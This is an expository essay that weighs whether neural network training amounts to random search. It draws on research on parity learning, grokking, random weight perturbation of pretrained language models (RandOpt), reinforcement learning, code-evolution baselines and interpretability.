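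Sign SGD uses only the sign of each weight's slope and moves every weight by the same amount. Kou and colleagues analysed a version that skips weights with very small slopes, which removes most of the noise from irrelevant bits. The result depends on the designer building the right value of *k* into the network, whose nodes raise their totals to the power *k*. The batches are again very large.

Width can partly compensate for imprecise gradients, since more nodes allow more queries at once. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) derives a minimum width for learners that rely on noisy gradients. Below that width, different parities produce the same record of all-zero gradients, so training cannot make progress toward the right one. For *k* above 2 and a fixed tolerance, the minimum width grows with *n*, even though a small network could represent the parity once it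 was known.

The lower bound no longer applies when the learner receives feedback on intermediate results. Suppose each example also shows the first secret bit, then the product of the first two, and then the product of all three. The learner can then find the positions one at a time, and with *n* = 50 it has at most 50 + 49 + 48 = 147 candidates to test instead of 19,600. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* studies training data of this form, where the intermediate products make it tractable to solve a problem believed to be hard from final labels alone. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) uses a weaker form of this idea, in which revealing one bit reduces a three-bit parity to a two-bit one.

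In *Learning through Internalization* (2026), a simplified transformer first learned a parity of 9 bits out of 20 with the intermediate products written out. The researchers then removed these products one by one, and the network's attention gradually concentrated on the nine secret positions, one of 167,960 possible sets of nine. A gradient that is almost uninformative for the final label can therefore become a good guide when training also rewards partial success.

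What guides training can also mislead it. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses two-bit parities in data that also contain a feature that correlates with the label but does not cause it. When this correlation is as strong as possible, SGD learns the shortcut and fails to learn the parity, even with a number of examples that would otherwise be enough. SGD favours whatever lowers the error soonest, which a blind search would not do.

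### Training without batch noise

The random choice of batches is the most obvious source of variation in SGD. If training worked by blind variation, removing this randomness should make the results much worse. Jonas Geiping and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization* by training image networks on CIFAR-10 with the gradient computed over the whole training set at every step.

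Switching to full batches without other changes gave much worse results. When the researchers also trained for longer, limited the size of the steps and added a penalty on large gradients, accuracy rose above 95%, comparable to well-tuned SGD. Earlier theory had suggested that the noise in SGD acts, on average, like such a penalty. The noise therefore helps, but a fixed term in the loss can replace it.

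The experiment removed only one source of randomness, since the starting weights were still random. Its result fits the other evidence about batches. In the parity experiments, the choice of batches hardly affected how long training took. In Abbe and Sandon's proof, single examples help because they carry details that averaging loses, not because their order is random.

### Choosing which random weights to keep

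Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) trained networks in a way that sounds like pure selection. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, they gave a large image network fixed random weights and learned only which connections to keep. One such network, cut to about 30% of its 69 million connections, classified ImageNet photographs about as well as a smaller standard network with trained weights.

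The variation here is blind, but the loss guides the selection. There are about 10^(18 million) ways to keep 30% of 69 million connections, far too many to try. The method gives every connection a score and uses those with the highest scores in each layer. After each batch, a connection's score rises or falls depending on whether backpropagation estimates that its signal would push the next node in a direction that lowers the loss. The method also updates the scores of connections that are switched off, so they can return.

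So the finished network consists entirely of random parts selected to fit the data, as the random-search view claims, but training used the gradient to select them. The choice of connections also contains a lot of information, nearly one bit per connection in the original network. Learning which weights to keep is closer to training a network whose weights have two possible values than to picking a good network from a random sample.

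### Delayed generalisation

Some networks fit their training data perfectly long before they suddenly start to generalise, which is called grokking. Barak and colleagues produced it with sparse parities by training repeatedly on a small, fixed set of examples with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Since the training error is already zero during the delay, one might suspect that the network is drifting at random.

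Beren Millidge proposed an account of this kind in the essay *Grokking 'grokking'* (2022). In his view, a network that fits the data wanders among the weights that fit and eventually reaches the region that generalises because that region is larger. In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025), Xiaotian Zhang and colleagues made a related comparison with glass, a disordered state that forms when a liquid cools too fast and that settles very slowly into a more stable one. They liken memorisation to the fast cooling and the later generalisation to the slow settling.

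To test this, they estimated how many weight settings give each combination of training loss and test accuracy in transformers that learned arithmetic. At low training loss, generalising networks were far more numerous than memorising ones, and no rare intermediate stage separated the two. An optimiser they based on the Wang-Landau method generalised without the delay. These counts show that a blind walk could end in generalisation, but not that ordinary training is such a walk, because weight decay and the remaining gradient both push the weights in definite directions.

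The rival account holds that training makes a directed change during the delay that accuracy does not show. Barak and colleagues point to Nanda and Lieberum's analysis of transformers trained on arithmetic, which found gradual internal progress. Two papers from October 2026 report something similar for parities. In *Replica Fragmentation and Glassy Dynamics in Parity Learning*, transformers had to get a whole block of outputs right, and averages over the outputs of many runs showed partial order well before most blocks were correct. *Percolation of Data Constraints and Reorganization of Boolean Function States* followed networks with 11 outputs, each of which depended on one more input bit than the last. By the paper's measure, differentiation had reached all 11 outputs in less than a third of the time to generalisation, but only the first nine were accurate when generalisation began.

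Not every task shows such early signs. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), networks judged whether two whole numbers had the same parity. One measure of hidden progress began to improve only about 50 passes through the data before the test loss did, another changed at the same time as the test loss, and the movement of the weights levelled off early. Hidden progress is well supported for sparse parities but not for grokking in general. A missing signal is weak evidence for a random walk, since the researchers had borrowed their measures from other tasks. The test that Barak and colleagues applied to parities would be more informative, because in a random walk a few of many repeated runs should generalise almost at once.

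## Random guessing and selection with pretrained models

Drawing all of a language model's weights at random almost never produces a good model, because the generator contains no information about the text the model has to predict. A search can instead draw candidates from weights near those of a model pretrained with gradient descent. The generator then contains most of what the model has learned, and random guessing works surprisingly well.

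### How common improvements are near pretrained weights

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added independent Gaussian noise to every weight of a pretrained language model and measured how often the noise improved it. If *s*(*w*) is the score of the weights *w* on some task, the solution density for an improvement of *m* is

δ(*m*) = P[*s*(*w* + ε) ≥ *s*(*w*) + *m*],

where ε gives every weight a random number with a spread of σ (0.005 in these measurements). A random search needs 1/δ(*m*) draws on average to find such an improvement.

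The density grew with model size for every value of *m* tested. With *m* = 0, the density is the share of perturbed models that do at least as well as the original. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this share rose from 0% for a model with 0.5 billion weights to 64% for one with 32 billion. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%.

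These shares overstate how common better models are. If noise changed which questions a model got right without making it better or worse overall, the score would still be at least as high about half the time. Part of the rise therefore reflects only that noise damages larger models less. But the density of perturbations that raised accuracy by at least 5% also grew with model size, which is harder to explain by reduced damage.

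The improved models were mostly specialists. Gan and Isola ranked 500 perturbations on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, writing and chemistry. Perturbations that did well on one task often did badly on another, and the rankings for different tasks were less alike for larger models. Gan and Isola call a neighbourhood dense with different specialists a thicket.

To find out what produces one, they trained a small network to continue several kinds of curve, such as sine waves, straight lines and square waves. They then tested 1,000 random perturbations of its weights on continuing a straight line. Without any training, no perturbation gave a good continuation. After training on the mixture, the network did not reliably continue the line as a line, but some of its perturbed versions did. After training on straight lines alone, the network was already almost perfect, so there was nothing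 to gain from perturbing it. Random guessing helped only after varied training, because small changes to the weights could then produce several different behaviours.

### RandOpt

Gan and Isola turned this finding into a method called RandOpt:

1. Draw *N* random perturbations of the pretrained weights.
2. Score each perturbed model on 200 examples of the task.
3. Keep the *K* models with the highest scores.
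4. For each new question, collect an answer from all *K* models and return the most common one.

The first three steps are random search in the strict sense, except that they keep *K* candidates instead of one. No draw depends on the result of another, so all the tests can run in parallel.

With *N* = 5,000 and *K* = 50, Gan and Isola compared RandOpt with an evolution strategy and with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement-learning methods. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, and training raises the probability of the attempts that score well. All the methods used the same amount of computation for training. The table of results covers seven tasks and six models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. RandOpt has a higher average than all three other methods in 26 of the 42 combinations of model and task. It did best in mathematics, leading in 19 of 24 combinations, and worst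 at putting a story's sentences in order, leading in one of six.

This comparison allowed RandOpt 50 answers per question and the other methods only one. Voting also helps the other methods. When the evolution strategy voted over 50 answers too, it was ahead of RandOpt in 26 of the 42 combinations and behind in 15. On Countdown, with a model of 7 billion weights, voting raised PPO, GRPO and the evolution strategy to about 79%, while RandOpt reached 85%. Gan and Isola could avoid most of the extra computation by training a single model on the 50 models' answers, though this training uses gradient descent. With 1.5 billion weights, the single model scored 74.9% on GSM8K, compared with 76.4% for the vote and 58.8% for the original model.

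Some of the gains also came from putting answers in the right format rather than from better mathematics. The answer checker for GSM8K could reject a correct number if it did not follow a required marker. In a test with a model of 3 billion weights, RandOpt scored 86.7%. Of this, 19.0 percentage points came from questions that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from questions that it had got wrong. Format also accounted for a large part of GRPO's gains. By subtraction, the original model scored about 56% in this test, compared with 79.8% in the main table. The main comparison presumably used more lenient marking, so we cannot tell how much of RandOpt's 7-point gain there came from format.

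RandOpt depends on pretraining. When it started from untrained weights, its score on Countdown stayed near zero at every model size. It also did not improve a version of GPT-2 with 0.1 billion weights, and its gains were large only for models with about 1.5 billion weights or more.

In 2001, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Sepp Hochreiter and Yoshua Bengio noticed that random guessing could solve some benchmarks of the time, and concluded that those benchmarks were too easy. Gan and Isola conclude instead that adaptation becomes easy once a model has a good enough representation of the problem. The two conclusions are compatible, because a task can be hard for an untrained network but easy for a pretrained one that has already learned most of what it needs through gradient descent.

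### One winner or fifty votes

A random search that kept only its best candidate would gain much less than one that took a vote of 50. Zhang, Yang and Kasneci (2026), in *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training*, compare the single best perturbation (*K* = 1) with a vote of 50 (*K* = 50) for five models and five tasks. Averaged over their table, the best perturbation scored 1.6 points higher than the original model, and the vote scored 14.4 points higher. In the most extreme case, a model with 8 billion weights scored 10.8% on Countdown before perturbation, 10.7% with the best perturbation, and 63.6% with the vote.

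The size of the single winner's gain is uncertain. In the table, it is 0.3 points for a 1.5-billion-weight model on GSM8K. Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) measured a gain of 4.6 points with 1,000 perturbations in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, and they quote a figure from Gan and Isola that amounts to a gain of 9.1 points.

Part of the difficulty is that the highest score among many candidates is usually a lucky one. Cendra and colleagues ranked 200 candidates by their scores on the 200 questions used for selection. Accuracy on a separate test at first rose with these scores, but among the best candidates it stayed at about 68% while the selection score climbed from about 80% to 88%. Luck would produce a climb of roughly this size. A model that is right 79% of the time has a typical sampling error of 2.9 points on 200 questions,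 so if the errors were independent, the luckiest of 200 such models would score about 8 points too high. Using 1,000 questions for selection produced better winners.

Simply averaging the 50 winners does not work either. Random directions in a space of billions of dimensions are almost at right angles to one another, so most of what each winner contributes cancels out. Zhang, Yang and Kasneci found that the winners varied along some of the same directions in all 25 combinations of model and task, but had a reproducible average direction in only ten. The researchers therefore gave more weight to perturbations that both scored well and agreed with the others, and tested the combined change on held-out examples before accepting it. With 500 perturbations, a tenth of RandOpt's number, the resulting single model gained 8.1 points on average. This method is close to an evolution strategy, which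 also combines the scores of many random perturbations into one directed step.

Yoshihara and Hamade (2026), in *Modular Norm RandOpt*, improved the generator instead. They adjusted the amount of noise added to each part of the network, because equal noise can affect some parts much more than others. On GSM8K, a vote among the winners from 25 such perturbations was more accurate than a vote among the winners from 300 ordinary ones. But independent draws were less effective than an evolution strategy at finding a single good model. With 3,000 evaluations each, the best single model from their method scored 16.2% on Countdown, while the evolution strategy's final model scored 35.7%. Their method beat the evolution strategy only by voting over 25 models, which scored 39.1%.

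### Evolution strategies after pretraining

Xin Qiu, Yulu Gan and colleagues showed in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) that evolution strategies could rival reinforcement learning at adapting language models with billions of weights. Gan and Isola used this method for their comparison, with 30 perturbations in each of 167 steps. With a model of 3 billion weights, the method scored 55.6% on Countdown, compared with 35.3% for PPO and 32.6% for GRPO. It did better than both in most of the 42 combinations.

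In a model with 3 billion weights, a step based on 30 perturbations is almost at right angles to the gradient, but this matters little if most directions hardly affect the task. Gan and Isola cite evidence that a few directions dominate in adapting a pretrained model, and Cendra and colleagues describe an extreme example in which training only 13 parameters brought a model to 91% on GSM8K. If so few directions matter, a blind search effectively takes place in a small space, and almost every random perturbation moves some distance within it.

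Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, found something similar with ordinary gradient training. They froze 18 language models and trained only one list of numbers per layer, which they added to the layer's output. This raised average accuracy across 17 tasks from 62.0% to 74.6%, matching a standard method that trains about a hundred times as many numbers. The added numbers were the same for every input, so any difference in how a model handled different questions had to come from its frozen weights. They conclude that pretraining had already produced the necessary abilities and that adaptation only switches them on.

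They then repeated the random search with 300 perturbations at each of several noise levels, kept the best 20, and tested these on new examples. On GSM8K, the search found at least one real improvement in 12 of the 18 models, but on average only a fifth of the selected perturbations still helped on the new examples. They also tried nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language or applying an arbitrary letter cipher. For each behaviour, they had measured how far a successful adaptation could be changed before it lost half its effect. The search found no improvement in the quarter of cases where this distance was smallest, and found one in 17% of cases in the quarter where it was largest. Thickets are therefore common for some tasks and absent for others.

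### Random changes to the output

The thickets may not explain RandOpt's success. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains and then obtained similar ones without changing any weights. Before a language model writes each token (a word or piece of a word), it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The researchers drew one random number for every token and added these same numbers to the logits throughout the test, which made the model slightly more likely to use some tokens and less likely to use others. They then kept the best sets of random numbers and took a vote, as in RandOpt.

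On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, this raised the score of a model with 7 billion weights from 63.3% to 81.3%, while perturbing all its weights the same number of times gave 74.7%. In a larger comparison with 5,000 perturbations, the two methods did not differ statistically significantly on 22 of 28 pairs of model and task. The random biases did significantly better on three of the remaining six pairs and significantly worse on the other three.

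This seems to be because small changes to the weights act mainly by shifting the logits. Dufour and colleagues' linear approximation of these shifts correctly predicted about 90% of the cases in which perturbing the weights changed the model's preferred token. A random bias shifts the logits directly, but more crudely.

For strong models, even the selection step was largely unnecessary. The researchers used ordinary random sampling to draw 50 answers to each question from the unperturbed 7-billion-weight model, then took a vote. This scored 92.1% on Countdown, slightly above the 91.7% from perturbing the weights 5,000 times. Gan and Isola had reported only 66.8% for voting with the same model, so their comparison probably made voting look much weaker than it can be. Selection did help weaker models, whose unfiltered answers were too often wrong for a vote to succeed.

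Dufour and colleagues do not rule out good specialists near the pretrained weights. But RandOpt's scores are weak evidence for them, because voting over varied answers produces most of the same gains. The experiments used models with at most 7 billion weights, so larger models might behave differently. Under either explanation, the search works because the pretrained model already gives correct answers a substantial probability, and random variation in the weights or the output is enough to produce them.

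### Policy gradient as random search

Reinforcement learning also varies the output and selects, but it feeds the results back into the weights. Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that a model with weights *w* gives the answer *y* to some problem, and let *R*(*y*) be the reward, for example 1 if a checker accepts the answer and 0 if it does not. The aim is to increase the expected reward, *J*(*w*) = Σ *p*(*y*) *R*(*y*), where the sum covers all possible answers. Only *p* depends on the weights. Since the slope of *p*(*y*) equals *p*(*y*) times the slope of log *p*(*y*), we get

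∇*J*(*w*) = E[*R*(*y*) ∇log *p*(*y*)],

which is an average over answers that the model itself produces. We can therefore estimate it by sampling *N* answers, and the policy-gradient update is

*w* ← *w* + (η/*N*) Σ (*R*(*yᵢ*) − *b*) ∇log *p*(*yᵢ*).

Here η sets the step size, and *b* is a reference level, such as the group's average reward, that reduces noise. The update makes answers with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable. PPO and GRPO refine this update.

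Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist who works on optimisation and control, argued in 2018 that policy gradient is random search. The formula uses only the value of the reward for each sampled answer, not its slope. The algorithm samples answers at random, scores them, and shifts toward the better ones. An evolution strategy works the same way, with almost the same formula, but samples perturbations of the weights rather than answers.

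Horia Mania, Aurelia Guy and Recht supported this argument with experiments in the same year. They trained very simple controllers for simulated walking robots by perturbing the controller's weights at random, comparing the rewards, and moving the weights toward the better perturbations. The method matched the best reinforcement-learning methods of the time on standard tests and took much less computation. They called it random search, but in the terminology used here it is an evolution strategy, because each step starts from the result of the last.

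Policy gradient is likewise not strictly random search, since its generator changes after every update, but it is much closer to blind variation and selection than pretraining is. In pretraining, the data contain the correct next token, and the gradient points toward it even if the model would almost never have produced it. Cziko called this instruction. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce an answer before the reward can favour it. Backpropagation calculates how to make that answer more likely, but it doesn't show which untried answer would be better.

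If the model solves a problem once in ten attempts and training samples 16 answers, at least one is correct 81% of the time. If the model solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts, all 16 answers are wrong 98% of the time. When all 16 are wrong, their rewards all equal the average, so the update is zero.

### Whether reinforcement learning only selects

If reinforcement learning can reward only what the model produces, it may only make existing abilities more reliable. To test this, researchers compare models by pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves each of two problems in 2% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256 is over 99%. If training raises the success rate to 60% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, the model becomes much more useful for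 a single attempt, with pass@1 rising to 30%, but it solves fewer problems overall, with pass@256 falling to 50%.

According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that standard reinforcement learning often improved pass@1 without expanding the set of problems the model could solve in many attempts, and sometimes narrowed that set. On this evidence, this training mostly selects among solutions that the base model could already find.

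*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that, after reinforcement learning, a model with 1.5 billion weights solved 29 GSM8K problems that it had previously got wrong when it always chose its most probable token. The researchers sampled 64 answers to each problem from the original model, and it produced a correct answer to all 29 at least once. It was right in 23.5% of single attempts, so correct answers to these problems were already fairly common before reinforcement learning. A correct final number doesn't prove correct reasoning, however, since a model with 64 attempts can sometimes reach a small whole number by luck.

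A team at NVIDIA reported in *ProRL* (2025) that longer training produced new abilities. After more than 2,000 training steps on varied tasks, their model could solve some problems on which the base model failed in every attempt. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* attributes the effect of short training mainly to better formatting and more reliable use of existing abilities, but reports that sustained training can modestly improve reasoning.

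By October 2026, the question was still open. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined it with a model of 4 billion weights on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the model's pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. If training only selected what the base model already found most likely, sampling from the base model in a way that strongly favours its more probable answers should give a similar gain. This helped a little on easier problems but gave no consistent gain on AIME.

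The researchers then let the base model write the answers but replaced its token with the trained model's wherever the two models had different first choices. These replacements, at about 4% of positions, raised pass@1 to 18.4% and achieved 90% of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, gave 13.2% on its own. When they kept this opening but used the base model's own first choice at each disagreement, pass@1 was 14.7%. Most of the remaining gain therefore depended on the trained model's choices.

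Both sides can use this result. The base model wrote 96% of each solution, so it already had most of the necessary skill. But the answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the remaining 4% is about 250 token choices. If only 20 of those were essential, and the base model would have made each with a probability of one half, about one attempt in a million would contain them all. Whether the base model could already produce such a solution therefore depends on how many attempts it is allowed.

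The experiment also confirmed that training reduces variety. In 256 attempts, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems, while the trained model solved 61.4%. The mixture ran both models at every token, so it used more computation for the same number of attempts.

Variation and selection could still explain new abilities that appear after long training, because each reinforcement learning update changes the generator. An answer that was once rare can become common, which makes further answers that build on it more likely. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* points out that standard training cannot start this process on the hardest problems, because the model produces no correct attempts to reward. One possible remedy is a curriculum, which orders problems from easier to harder, and the paper claims that this can enable a model to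 solve problems that its base version could not. The evidence therefore fits the view that short training mostly selects from a fixed range of answers, but it does not establish a permanent limit.

### Random baselines for program search

In some systems, a language model proposes programs and an automatic test scores them, while the model's weights stay fixed. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, improved several mathematical results in this way. It prompts the model to improve on earlier programs and keeps a varied collection of good ones. In *ShinkaEvolve*, Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) describe a similar open system that adds rules for choosing which programs to build on and for rejecting proposals too similar to earlier ones. They report that it found a new best arrangement of circles in a square after only 150 samples.

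*Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested two simple methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems to see how much the machinery of code evolution contributes. The first method samples many independent programs from a language model and keeps the best, which is random search in the strict sense with a pretrained generator. The second works in rounds, and each new request includes a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, regardless of their scores. This sequential method matched AlphaEvolve on four of the nine problems and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on seven.

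A longer version of the study, *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026), limited each method to 20 dollars per problem. Under that limit, the sequential method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems, and independent sampling did so on four. Without the limit, the sequential method also matched ShinkaEvolve on a seventh, circle packing. The researchers could afford only one run of ShinkaEvolve per problem, so chance may have affected individual results. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance. On the problem of how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions, it reached 593, compared with 438 for both simple methods and 402 for ShinkaEvolve.

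These results look very different from those of AutoML-Zero, where evolution clearly beat random search. The main difference is that AutoML-Zero assembled instructions at random, while a language model trained on enormous numbers of human programs usually generates sensible candidates. When good candidates are common, a sophisticated method of choosing among them helps less.

Noise also distorted selection in another test, as it had among perturbed models. The searches designed programs that combine several calls to a language model to solve AIME problems. The searches scored each design on only three passes through the problems, and the winning designs did much worse on new problems. They all scored lower than a simple majority vote that the researchers had written by hand.

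How people state a problem can matter more than which of these methods they use. One of the nine problems, which concerns a mathematical inequality, is to make a certain number as small as possible. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods lowered the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions that was also easier to optimise. With the same budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large.

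## What the random-search description explains and what it leaves out

RandOpt actually guesses at random and keeps the best guesses. But if we can choose the test freely, we can describe any learner this way, even one that never guesses. We then learn nothing about a learner from the description, so the random-search view needs limits on what counts as a generator and a selector.

### How to turn anything into a random search

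Statisticians use a method called rejection sampling to draw from a complicated distribution with the help of a simple one. Suppose a language model gives each text *x* of a fixed length the probability *q*(*x*), and its likeliest text has probability *q*ₘₐₓ. We draw a text uniformly at random from all *N* possible texts and accept it with probability

*q*(*x*) / *q*ₘₐₓ.

If the test rejects the text, we draw again. The most likely text always passes, and a text half as likely as that one passes half the time, so the accepted texts have exactly the same distribution as the model's own texts. In this sense, everything a language model writes is the result of guessing uniformly and testing each guess.

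The chance that a draw passes is the average of this ratio over all *N* texts. The model's probabilities add up to 1, so this average is 1/(*N* × *q*ₘₐₓ), and the search takes *N* × *q*ₘₐₓ draws on average to accept one text. For texts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, *N* is 50,000²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10⁹³. If the most likely text has a probability of 0.1, the search needs about 10⁹³ draws on average.

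The number of draws is impractically large, but the larger problem is that the test has to contain the whole language model, because applying it requires knowing *q*(*x*) for any text that comes up. The generator contributes nothing specific to language. We could describe a pocket calculator in the same way, as a device that guesses whole numbers and, when someone enters 17 × 23, rejects every guess except 391. That description gives the correct output but doesn't explain how the calculator multiplies.

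Training can be described the same way. A computer stores weights with limited precision, so there are finitely many possible networks, and SGD ends at each of them with some probability. Drawing networks uniformly at random and keeping one that passes a suitable test would reproduce those probabilities exactly. The claim about outcomes would then be true of every learner, but only because the test is built from how often that learner reaches each network.

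The description becomes informative again once we restrict it. We have to fix the generator before looking at the trained networks, since otherwise it could put all its probability on them. The selector has to be simple, such as "no errors on the training data", and must not refer to what training produces. The claim about outcomes can then be false, and it was false in several of the experiments that compared random sampling with SGD. A description of the training process also needs a limit on the number of draws, because no computer can make 10⁹³ of them.

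RandOpt meets all these conditions. But its pretrained weights came from gradient training, so the description covers only the last stage of how the model got its abilities. The conditions also leave some room for dispute, because "no training errors" and "a loss below 0.01" are both simple selectors, and the sampling experiments suggest that the choice between them can change the result.

### Which function, how training finds it, and how the network computes it

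People often describe machine learning as a search without meaning that it is random. Ajeya Cotra, in *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”*, introduces it to general readers as a search over computer programs. Her account has four parts: a space of candidate programs, training data, a measure of performance, and an optimisation algorithm that specifies how to look for a good candidate. She presents SGD as an improvement on testing a few random changes and picking the best, since with SGD it is as if one "got to try every possible direction at once".

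Linear regression, one of Cotra's examples, fits a straight line, *y* = *ax* + *b*, to a set of points. It can be described as a search in which the candidates are all possible lines and the measure of performance is the squared error. But a formula gives the best *a* and *b* directly, so, as Cotra notes, the algorithm does not have to search in the usual sense. The search description correctly identifies which line regression returns but doesn't explain how the algorithm finds it.

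A further question for a neural network is how the finished network computes its function. In the search with three yes/no inputs, for example, a network could compute "copy the first input" with a single node that passes on the first input and ignores the other two. Another network could have eight nodes, each detecting one of the eight input rows, and answer yes for any of the four rows where the first input is yes. The two networks give the same answer on every row, but an engineer would have to modify them very differently.

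The random-search description is most useful for explaining which function training reaches. In this description, the architecture's random weights generate candidate functions and the training data select among them. It predicts that a network with far more weights than examples can still generalise, that the network will do better when the true function is simple, and that weakening its simplicity bias will hurt it on simple targets. Experiments agree with all three predictions. Networks found by random sampling also do poorly on many of the same test images as networks trained with SGD.

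The random-search description predicts much less about the order in which a network learns things. A search by independent draws makes no partial progress before a candidate passes, whereas gradient training picks up the strongest pattern in a matrix first, or a shortcut before a parity. A defender could extend the description by making the selection test gradually stricter. Random networks that only have to fit the data loosely would mostly compute very simple functions, and more complex ones would appear as the required fit became closer. This would predict that networks learn simple patterns before complex ones, which is often right. It would still not predict how long each stage takes, such as the long plateau before a network learns a hidden parity, because that depends on the size of the gradients.

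With a fixed generator and selector, the random-search description also predicts the same result for every optimiser and every setting. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, rescaling the starting weights greatly improved SGD but left random sampling unchanged. To predict the effect of such a change, we have to look at how the optimiser updates the weights. We also have to do this to predict how much compute training needs, because a theory based on independent draws would wrongly imply that training a language model is infeasible.

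### Whether trained systems contain mechanisms

Wolfram concludes from the random-search view that a trained system usually has no mechanism that a person could explain, only a complicated computation that happens to give the right results. His reason is computational irreducibility, his term for processes whose outcome nobody can predict without running every step. He compares training to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around, where the only explanation for the wall's particular pattern is that those stones were available.

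In one task Wolfram set for his small systems, a pattern had to survive for exactly 50 rows. A person can solve it by putting a single copy of one rule in the right place in an array that otherwise uses the other rule, but random mutation usually found tangled arrays. Wolfram also engineered arrays from the logical formula for a function. People can follow how these work, but the one he compared with the arrays found by mutation was considerably larger. He infers that forcing a learner to be understandable would deprive it of most of its power.

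One of his own results counts against a general conclusion. On a survival task, he replaced random mutation with a method that always makes the best single change, starting from a uniform array. The method was slow, but it found what he calls a very "mechanical" solution. So whether a trained system is understandable can depend on how it was trained. Random mutation also keeps changes that don't affect the error, and nothing in the procedure removes the clutter they leave. Much gradient training uses weight decay, which works against such clutter, so random mutation may exaggerate how messy trained systems have to be.

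The best-known counterexample comes from Neel Nanda and colleagues, who in 2023 worked out how a small transformer adds numbers modulo 113. This is addition on a clock with 113 hours, where the count returns to 0 after 112. The network turned each number into positions on a few circles, each with its own speed of rotation. For an input *a* and a speed *w*, it represented the position by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). It then combined the positions of the two inputs with identities from school trigonometry, such as

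cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*),

and gave each possible answer *c* a score that was roughly the sum of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) over all the speeds. For the correct answer every cosine is 1, so the scores add up. For a wrong answer the cosines differ from one another and partly cancel.

Wolfram thought we should not generally expect explanations of this kind. Nanda and colleagues also tested this one by removing frequencies from the network. Its answers got worse when they removed one of the important frequencies, but not when they removed the others. The numbers in the network have no obvious pattern until one analyses them by frequency, so looking random in a picture is weak evidence that an array has no mechanism.

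The example also shows that the function does not determine the mechanism. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that networks trained on the same modular addition task could learn a different method. Fairly small changes to the architecture or the starting weights could change which method they learned. A description that predicts only the function cannot distinguish these networks.

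Later work has found mechanisms in less artificial cases than modular addition, a mathematical task for which any good solution might have to be tidy. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's language models completed a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model activated an internal representation of Texas, then used it to reach Austin. When the researchers replaced this representation with one of California, the model answered Sacramento. In *Learning through Internalization*, the trained transformer's attention showed which bits it used to compute the parity.

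Wolfram's account allows for such cases. He writes that every irreducible system contains "pockets" of reducibility, where simple laws hold, and he mentions the smooth curves of falling loss as a possible example. He doubts whether the pockets will coincide with anything we care about. The representation of Texas clearly does, but the researchers at Anthropic also reported that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. His general pessimism is therefore stronger than the evidence supports, but researchers are still far from explaining an entire language model this way.

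*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), by Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, offers some evidence on how making a network understandable affects its ability. The researchers trained language models in which nearly all the weights had to be zero. On simple tasks, the parts of the network responsible were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a similar loss, and the researchers could follow some of them step by step. The restriction made a model of a given size less capable, as Wolfram would expect. But larger models offered a better combination of ability and clarity, so the trade-off between the two is not fixed.

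### Campbell's answer to directed steps

A defender of the random-search view may accept that gradient steps are directed but say that this changes nothing important. Campbell gave grounds for this reply in his 1960 article. He called directed methods "shortcuts" and argued that a shortcut is a product of earlier blind variation and selection and still involves some when it is used. For example, someone who plans a route at home avoids wandering through the streets but still tries out possible turns in imagination.

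The claim about origins is plausible for gradient descent, though hard to check. Augustin-Louis Cauchy described the method in 1847, using calculus developed by generations of people whose failed ideas are mostly lost. AutoML-Zero showed that blind mutation can arrive at backpropagation, at least when researchers supply suitable operations, but this shows only that such an origin is possible. Cauchy could derive his method from the fact that a smooth function is nearly straight over short distances. Calling that derivation blind requires assuming that his reasoning included blind trials nobody observed, and the same assumption makes Campbell's theory hard to test.

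Backpropagation does not operate by random search. It uses the chain rule to calculate the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, without trying out any alternatives. SGD picks its batches at random, but training on the full data set can work about as well. Given its starting weights, a full-batch run is a fixed calculation with no variants to select from.

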